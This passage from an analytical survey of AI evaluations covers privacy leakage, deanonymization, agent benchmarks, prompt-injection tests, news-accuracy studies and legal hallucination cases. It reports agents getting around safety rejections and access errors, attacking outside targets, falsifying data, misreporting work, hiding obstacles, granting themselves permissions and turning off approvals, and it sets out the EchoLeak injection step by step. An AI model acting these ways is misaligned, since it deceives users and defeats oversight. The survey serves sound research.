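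These are best-case results for the guessing program, because the researchers report the most revealing type of request for each model. The traces were strong in some kinds of numerical output and close to zero in open-ended writing and conversation. Longer secrets were also much safer. With eight digits, the program's best accuracy was 41% per digit, so it would get all eight right less than 0.1% of the time if its successes on different digits are independent.

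The observer must also know which model is running and how long the secret is, and must have collected many outputs from that model beforehand. The instructions must name the specific value to protect, because a general request to be discreet left nothing for the program to detect. A secret of unknown length, in an assistant that mostly writes letters, would be a far harder target.

Fairoze and colleagues report that more capable models tended to leak more. This finding is tentative because it rests on eight models and uses a public leaderboard to measure capability. In one of their supporting analyses, the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they left out either of two models.

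The researchers also tried the approach on personal data, using one of the fictional people from CIMemories. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote routine messages with 15 randomly chosen memories in its context window, and a classifier guessed which memories were there. It detected 64% of those present but raised a false alarm for 32% of those absent. A judge that looked only for explicit mentions detected 8%, with 2.4% false alarms. At the same false alarm rate as the judge, the classifier detected 14%.

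Some memories influence a message without appearing in it, so a judge that reads only the text will undercount them. But the classifier could only tell that a memory was present, and it detected just 14% of them. For an ordinary user, the details an assistant writes out in full are still the more obvious danger.

### Identifying people from public posts

A model can also identify someone without access to confidential data. People who write under a pseudonym often mention details that are harmless on their own, such as their job, city or hobbies. An investigator could always combine these details to identify the writer, but this took hours, which protected most people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with web search can do it for $1 to $4 per person.

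Researchers selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so their identities were known. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its identifications were correct. In a separate test, a method using language models matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, with 99% of its matches correct. An older technique matched 0.1% at the same precision.

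Unlike most of the privacy experiments, this one used real people's data. To limit harm, Lermen and colleagues did not try to identify Hacker News users who were actually anonymous, and they withheld the details of their agent. But they tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It appeared to correctly identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

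The 67% is probably too high for pseudonymous users in general, because people who link a forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide and may leave more clues in their posts. Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of wrong guesses to change less across users, because a careful system can abstain when the clues are weak.

Even so, the 90% precision depends on every person in the test being findable. Suppose someone runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, and only 100 of the owners have left enough traces online to be identified. At the same rate as in the test, it would identify 67 of them correctly. If it also named the wrong person for 7.4% of all the accounts, as it did in the test, it would make 74 false identifications, more than the correct ones, and each could attribute a stranger's posts to someone who didn't write them.

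## Tests of tool use in simulated workplaces

An agent with tools can issue refunds, edit customer records and send mail, and its written replies may look fine even when it has changed the wrong record. Researchers use simulated workplaces to catch such mistakes. On one current test, the leading agent completes 94% of its objectives but loses about a sixth of the credit because it breaks company rules.

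### Building and grading a workplace

Researchers build simulated workplaces from programs that respond to tool calls as a mail service, customer database or file store would. They fill these programs with invented records and add company rules, and sometimes a second language model plays a customer. The agent works through a request as it would in a real office, but its tool calls change only the invented data. Grading software then checks whether the resulting data is correct.

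Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. Zapier sells software that connects business applications, and it built AutomationBench from patterns of work on its platform. In the example, an agent has to record a sale and notify the right people. The request does not include the rules about whom to notify, so the agent has to find them in an email. The grading software then makes six checks:

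- The record for the right deal, not a similar one, shows the sale as won.
- The executive team has an email with the deal's name, its value of $156,000 and the customer's "Enterprise" tier.
- The support escalation team has the same details, because the customer's parent company has a critical support case open.
- The vice-president for sales has no notice of the sale.
- The small-business team has no notice.
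- The general sales team has no notice.

Most of these checks are meant to catch a specific wrong detail in a tool call. If the agent converts the currency incorrectly, the value is wrong. If it uses an out-of-date tier, the vice-president gets a notice, and if it looks up a similarly named account, the small-business team gets one. In each case the tool call may still be well formed, so the mail program sends the message.

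Grading by the final state lets an agent take any route to the right result, and no judge model has to interpret its answer. But it can miss failures that don't change the data, such as opening a salary file the agent didn't need or telling its user that it had checked a figure when it hadn't. To catch these, testers also have to examine the agent's tool calls and its final message.

### Completing a task every time

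Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that makes AI customer service agents, published a test called tau-bench in 2024. One language model acts as an agent for an online shop or an airline, and a second plays a customer who reveals details gradually. The agent must follow a written policy that specifies, for example, which bookings it may change. The grading software compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct one and checks that the customer received any information they needed.

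Customers with the same problem should get the same result, so tau-bench repeats each task and measures how often the agent succeeds on every one of k tries. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

This measure, written pass^k, is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. For the same agent, pass@5 is 99.97%. Pass@k is reasonable for a programmer who can run five attempts and keep the one that works, but not for a shop issuing refunds, because each attempt takes effect.

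To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c successes and compute

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the probability that k runs picked at random all succeeded. If an agent succeeds on six of eight runs, its pass^2 for that task is 15/28, or about 54%.

Agents with the same average success rate on one try can have different pass^k scores. An agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each task on each try has a pass^5 of 33%, while an agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. The second agent is easier to manage, because a company can identify the tasks it fails and give them to people. Tau-bench's first results showed considerable inconsistency. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks,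 and it completed fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks on all eight tries.

Two successors make the work more realistic. According to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support in which the agent and the customer must both take actions, so the agent has to give instructions that the customer can follow. In τ³-Banking, the agent must find the relevant rules in a large, unstructured collection of documents before it carries out several steps for a bank customer.

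### Objectives and broken rules

AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on a private set of Zapier's tasks, measures what an agent achieves separately from what it breaks. It has 657 tasks in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, and 40 simulated applications, including versions of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026), each of nearly 12,000 checks is either an objective the agent must achieve or a guardrail, a condition that is true at the start and must still be true at the end. These guardrails are business rules used for scoring and do not restrict what the agent can do.

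In Zapier's example, the first three checks would be objectives and the last three would be guardrails. Zapier's leaderboard requires an agent to pass every check. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, and its main score is the share of objectives a model completes without violating any guardrails.

When the test launched in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%. It had completed 73% of the objectives, but about a third of those earned no credit because of violations. By late November, Gemini 4 Neon had the top score, 79.3%. It had completed 94% of the objectives and lost credit for about a sixth of those because of violations. Agents have therefore quickly become better at finishing the work and at doing so within the rules, but the leading agent now loses more credit to violations than to unfinished work.

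Violation counts can mislead on their own. Gemma 3 27B, a small, older model, averages 0.00 violations per task, the lowest figure on the leaderboard. An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, just as a model can avoid factual errors by always abstaining. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports the number of objectives completed per violation. In July, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best ratio at 15.0, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 13.5.

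A model may also break fewer rules simply because it takes fewer actions. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 0.55 rules per task and GPT-5.5 broke 0.66, but Opus made 35 tool calls per task and GPT-5.5 made 49. Opus therefore had about 1.6 violations per 100 calls, and GPT-5.5 had 1.3. Opus was still the better choice based on violations per task, since a company cares about the finished task, but the figures don't show that its individual actions were safer.

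Agents' success also varied with the type of work. Across all the models in the July results, they completed about a third of the objectives in finance and about 60% in support and operations. A company that tested an agent only on support tickets could badly overestimate how well it would handle invoices. The test also runs each task only once, so it can't show whether an agent that followed the rules would do so again.

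### Actions beyond the request

OpenAI tests its models in imitation workplaces with messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales software. The tasks deliberately include ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, although each has a safe way to finish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these rates of harmful outcomes for models without the confirmation policy that normally tells them when to ask for approval:

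| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the outcomes below | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.0% |

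The rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate, so the categories must have different denominators. OpenAI presumably calculated each rate only over tasks where that outcome was possible. An agent that handles payments may therefore be riskier than one would expect from the overall rate.

GPT-6 Astra improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol even before any approval step was added. On a separate page about Astra, OpenAI reports 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Claude Fable 5.1 had a bit less than half of Sol's rate. The 89% figure doesn't match the table, where Astra's overall rate is 82% below Sol's, so the two comparisons probably used different tasks or settings. The comparison with Anthropic's model is also not fully independent, because OpenAI designed the test and trained Astra to be careful with consequential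 actions.

Other tests begin just after something has blocked the agent. In one, a second model has rejected a command that looks unsafe. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the rejection in 5% of runs, usually with a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, the agent has met an ordinary access error or content rule in the workplace software. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in this second test were mostly low, but the higher rates suggest that an agent may stop at an explicit refusal and still try to get around an access error.

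GPT-6 Astra's results also varied sharply between two tests of a similar temptation. OpenAI gave models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a shortcut in a part of the test system that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none. The UK's AI Security Institute then gave Astra a simulated hacking exercise in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

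One clear sentence reduced the rate from 12% to 0.4%, which strongly supports stating limits instead of expecting a model to infer them. Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's test would have been a poor predictor of its behaviour in the institute's test.

### False and incomplete reports

Users often see only an agent's closing message, so a false report of success can leave a mistake uncorrected. OpenAI tests for this with coding tasks chosen to encourage misreporting, such as falsely claiming to have run a check. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, the model gets a task that needs web search, but the search tool doesn't work. Sol failed to mention the failure ten times as often as Astra.

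Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, asked models to label data in a simulated research project. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. When Apollo questioned Astra afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them, so asking an agent whether it did the work properly is not a reliable check.

Not all of these improvements continued. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of omission in a section called "Blocker Deception".

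Suppose a mailbox owner asks an assistant to total three suppliers' invoices, and one attachment won't open. If the assistant adds up the other two and reports the sum as the full total, it hasn't exceeded its permissions or sent anything to the wrong person, but the owner may set a budget using the wrong figure. A model's reports can therefore become less reliable even as its actions become safer, and a company that looks only at rates of improper actions will miss this.

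### Planted instructions

Tests of prompt injection add an attacker to the simulated workplace. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, set a pattern for these tests. It has 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, messaging service, bank and travel agency. The researchers paired these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending money to the wrong account, to make 629 security cases. In each case, a tool returns data containing a planted instruction, and software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

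Without the first check, a weak agent could look secure just because it can't complete the steps the attacker wants. In the original results, models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents less than 25% of the time.

Recent models do far better. In an automated test by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks through outside content and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. But the automated attacker is part of GPT-Red, the system OpenAI used to train Astra to resist attacks, so Astra may do less well against attackers who work differently.

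A test by the security firm Gray Swan is more independent. It uses 1,810 attacks selected from the firm's red-teaming arenas in early 2026, where the attackers' goals included stealing data, destroying data and making unauthorized payments. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls the version of Astra in this test a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", so the 8.5% may reflect added safeguards as well as the model's own resistance.

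This result depends on the number of attempts. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in about 45% of scenarios. If attacks instead always worked in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, 100 attempts would succeed in no more scenarios than 15. The true rate for 100 attempts is probably between 8.5% and 45%, but it can't be determined from a single figure for 15 attempts. The attacks were also written before Astra's release in September, so their writers could not study its weaknesses.

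Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task where they could find a simulated message board filled with posts urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% figure is not an estimate of how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use.

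### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently in a simulated workplace than in a real one if it identifies the task as a possible test. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because these mentions were so frequent and testing lasted only three days.

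GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that over time tests will become more misleading and the challenges harder, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores has lost ground. This is plausible but assumes that awareness mainly makes models look better than they are.

Results from the AI Security Institute suggest that recognizing a simulation could also make models look worse. Astra often considered whether the hacking exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly recognized that they were fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers incorrectly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their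 limits.

### Rates in ordinary work

Most of these tests focus on difficult situations because failures on routine requests may be rare. To estimate what happens in more typical work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra regenerate the last turn of each conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, which OpenAI defines as something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

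Sol received 73 such flags, and Astra received 34, or 0.063% of its tasks. Astra's rate of harmful outcomes in the deliberately difficult workplace tasks was more than 50 times as high, at 3.4%, though the two tests count different things. Minor flags, for problems such as overstated success, were much more common, appearing on 13.6% of the coding tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

In some of the serious cases, an agent weakened the controls on it. One user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected applications and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. In another case, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, but it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read messages.

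The simulation was fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the real ending from a pair, one real and one simulated, it chose Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The reduction in flags also persisted when OpenAI left out cases where either model mentioned being tested. However, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehaviour.

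Even a low rate can produce many failures when agents do a lot of work. At a rate of 0.063%, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks would get about six serious flags. If it ran that many every day, the harm from the flagged behavior would depend on what the agents had permission to change and how soon somebody noticed.

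## Studies of assistants in everyday use

In 2025, journalists checked four popular assistants' answers to questions about the news and found a serious problem in 45% of them. Serious inaccuracies affected 20% of the answers, and bad sourcing accounted for much of the other problems. Studies like this test the finished product, including its web search and default settings, so they come closer to what users see than benchmarks do. But they are slow, and companies often replace the models soon after the results appear.

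### News answers from four assistants

The BBC ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers drew the questions from audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and did not pick them to be difficult. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reports where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

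The table gives the share of answers with a "significant" problem. For facts, this means an inaccuracy that could materially mislead a reader. The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out errors in direct quotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
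| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini had twice as many problem answers as any other assistant, yet it made the fewest serious factual errors outside quotations. Most of its failures were claims that the cited source did not support or answers that cited no source. In one answer, it treated a satirical Radio France programme as a factual source and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Without Gemini, the overall figure of 45% would be about 34%. Because the 45% includes these sourcing failures, people who quote it as the share of false answers greatly overstate that share.

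Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with a quotation. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity apparently invented two quotations and reworded a third.

Many factual errors came from outdated information. Weeks after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants still named him as pope in some answers, and Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Benchmarks with fixed answers, such as AA-Omniscience, largely miss such errors because their questions must stay valid for months.

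Like the benchmarks, the study found that assistants rarely decline to answer. They refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in a smaller BBC study a few months earlier. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search. Search gives a model something to say about almost any question, but the pages it finds may not contain the answer.

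The study has some limits. The journalists worked for the organizations whose reports the assistants used. Ordinary users rarely ask for a particular broadcaster's reports. The journalists also did not rate answers written by people, so the 45% has no human baseline.

The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds. Answers with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Inaccurate answers fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect. The second round was easier because it had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, but it used free versions of the assistants, while the first had used mostly paid versions.

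The EBU (2025) wrote that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. The 2025 results were still being cited at an event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those results cover assistants running on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

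### Newer tests on current affairs

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions about public information in the UK every day for ten weeks. The questions covered simple facts and contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects.

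Outdated answers remained a problem, however, and several models gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Someone who relied on such an answer could miss a benefit or a deadline. In a few cases, a chatbot also changed its answer from one day to the next, which a user who asks only once cannot detect. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that models often get a question wrong in one wording and right in another.

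Two August 2026 tests of how chatbots handle false claims had different results. In one, the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the other test, Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published its own articles about them.

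The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Many journalists and fact-checkers debunk state propaganda, so a chatbot with web search can find their corrections. A fake image that started spreading yesterday may have only one correction so far, or none.

### Developers' measurements

Developers can see what people actually ask, so they can estimate error rates on a much wider range of subjects than the news. For GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had another model with web access grade the answers. The website Aigazine gives the results for the versions that reason before answering:

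| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An answer is more likely to contain an error than any single claim in it is to be wrong, just as a long task is more likely to fail than any single step. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with about seven claims would have a 5.8% chance of containing an error. GPT-5.1 did worse than its predecessor on both measures, so an update does not always make an assistant more accurate.

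These rates are far below the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, which uses harder questions and a different denominator. Many everyday prompts, such as a request to rewrite an email, also need few outside facts.

The gap between OpenAI's 5.8% and the 20% of news answers with a serious inaccuracy is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested a later, stronger model on a different mix of questions, and an AI grader may miss errors that a specialist journalist would catch. It may also miss errors it shares with the tested model, since OpenAI may have trained both on similar text.

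Two of OpenAI's newer reports, the system card for GPT-6 Astra and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), instead test hallucination on cases flagged by users. These cases are useful for comparing models because they concentrate on questions that have caused trouble before. But they can't show the error rate in ordinary use, and they leave out errors that no user noticed. For example, an invented but plausible date of birth would probably never be flagged.

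### Invented citations in courts and journals

Court decisions are a public record of errors that people using AI assistants didn't catch. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI-invented material, most often citations of cases that don't exist. The database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

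Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries involve people representing themselves. Others involve lawyers, an expert witness in Germany and a judge in Colombia. In one US case, a lawyer researched real cases and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. The filing contained three invented cases and misrepresented two others. In another, the court let a plaintiff file an index to verify the citations, and the index contained more hallucinations.

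The total of 2,334 cases doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It would be alarming out of 10,000 such filings but trivial out of 10 million. Charlotin told Robert, in effect, that there are not that many cases, and he does not consider hallucinations a major problem. But the database misses invented citations that lawyers removed before filing, or that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed.

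The count also depends on how easily cases can be found. According to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68%) were in the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his US coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible there. The high US share therefore does not mean that American lawyers are more careless than others.

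Changes over time raise the same difficulty. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. The article argues that better detection was probably not the reason, since searchers would then also have found many more cases from earlier years. That doesn't rule out better detection, because if a judge in 2023 didn't think to check whether a cited case existed, there is no decision about it to find.

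The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible, but the latest counts are probably incomplete. The 2026 cases total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years if the quarters go by the date of the decision. In mid-December 2025, the database had only 690 cases, 254 fewer. Decisions from the rest of that month might account for 80 of the difference, so Charlotin must have added well over 100 older cases later. The count for the third quarter of 2026 may grow in the same way.

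*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate UK collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Matthew Lee, a barrister, knew of only two or three UK cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to solve the problem by then. He lists 64% of the entries under people without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, and that the collection includes suspected and disputed cases in which AI may not have been used.

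A rate is easier to calculate for scientific papers because researchers can count the papers they searched. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported on all 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It confirmed 100 invented references in 51 of the papers, about 1% of the total. If a typical paper has 50 references, roughly one reference in 2,400 was invented. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the more important limitation is that authors and reviewers had already had a chance to remove them. The models' own error rate may therefore be much higher.

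### What providers do with conversations

CIMemories and similar privacy tests measure what a model reveals. In everyday use, privacy also depends on what data the provider keeps, and a model that never revealed private information would not change that.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 28 documents, including privacy policies and related pages, from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. Some appeared to keep chats indefinitely. The researchers could study only what the companies had written, so they could not establish how much personal information the companies removed before training or whether the companies followed their own policies.

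The details differed between providers in 2025, and companies revise them often:

- **Training.** OpenAI let ChatGPT users turn training off in the settings. But if a user who had done so rated an answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI could still use the whole conversation. Business products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were generally exempt from training by default.
- **Retention.** OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days.
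- **Human review.** Google let reviewers read some Gemini conversations, and kept the reviewed ones for up to three years even if the user deleted the originals. It advised users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

A setting that is on by default mostly affects people who never look for it, so it is a poor guide to what users would choose if a provider asked them directly.

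A provider may have to keep chats that it intends to delete. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted it as evidence in their copyright case. The order covered chats from free and paying consumers, including chats they had deleted, but not those from enterprise customers. OpenAI's duty under this order to save new chats ended in September 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing names helps, but experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that the remaining details can sometimes identify a writer.

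A federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). Legal privilege normally lets clients keep their discussions with a lawyer out of evidence. Someone who asks an assistant how strong the case against them is could be creating evidence for the other side.

In 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues at Duke University published interviews with 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health. Participants mistakenly believed that the rules protecting what they tell a licensed therapist also covered these conversations. The sample is too small to show how common this misunderstanding is.

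### Whether people check the answers

The harm from a false answer depends partly on whether the user checks it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% checked some of it and 11% never did. They checked more when an error would matter, for example in a university essay, and less when they wanted a simple fact.

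About half of the participants (49%) said their experience of hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote. Their answers therefore reflect the effect of the questionnaire as well as their earlier experience.

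Ryser and colleagues' sample probably does not represent people from similar cultural backgrounds, although they consider it large and varied enough to do so. They recruited through their university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and people chose whether to take part. A larger sample would not remove this self-selection bias. The participants were probably better informed than most people, since 82% already knew about hallucinations. The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for its percentages.

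Other surveys suggest that people check less. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because someone who checks only important answers could report both checking output and relying on it unchecked. But all the figures are self-reported, and some participants in the 192-person study said they always verified AI output but also admitted using its summaries uncritically. Chat logs or recordings of people at work would be better evidence.

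Sources that look convincing can also discourage checking. Earlier experiments reviewed by Ryser and colleagues found that people tend to trust an answer with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically falls if they look the references up, but many never do. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest would not see the sourcing errors that the EBU found in 31% of news answers.

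Some groups have high trust in AI despite these errors. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that younger people are more likely than older ones to say they see inaccurate news from chatbots. The surveys cover different countries and questions, but people can trust AI and still notice its errors. Half of the participants in the 192-person study said that hallucinations had not changed their trust.

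## Reports of leaks and damaging actions

Researchers have repeatedly shown that one message from a stranger can make an AI office assistant leak private data, though the best-known demonstrations have no known victims. Other agents have caused trouble without an attacker. One deleted a company's live database, and another sent the police a made-up tip about a murder. These case reports describe how a failure happened, but few include the counts needed to tell how common it is.

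### Planted instructions in emails and forms

EchoLeak is a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other office software. Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could read. It could not send email, so it might have seemed unable to leak anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how data could get out anyway:

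1. An attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot's search brings the email into the context window alongside internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the planted instructions and includes an image in its answer. The image's web address contains confidential data.
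4. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the data in it, to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had three protections along this path, and each had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, but it missed wording that seemed to address a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch a page from any address.

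Of the three protections that failed, only the classifier did so by misjudging language. The other two were fixed rules, which are supposed to work whatever the model outputs. They failed because they left out a case.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June. The fix reportedly included an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is fair because it worked on a widely used product, but the term doesn't mean that anyone stole data. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out an attack, because the planted email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

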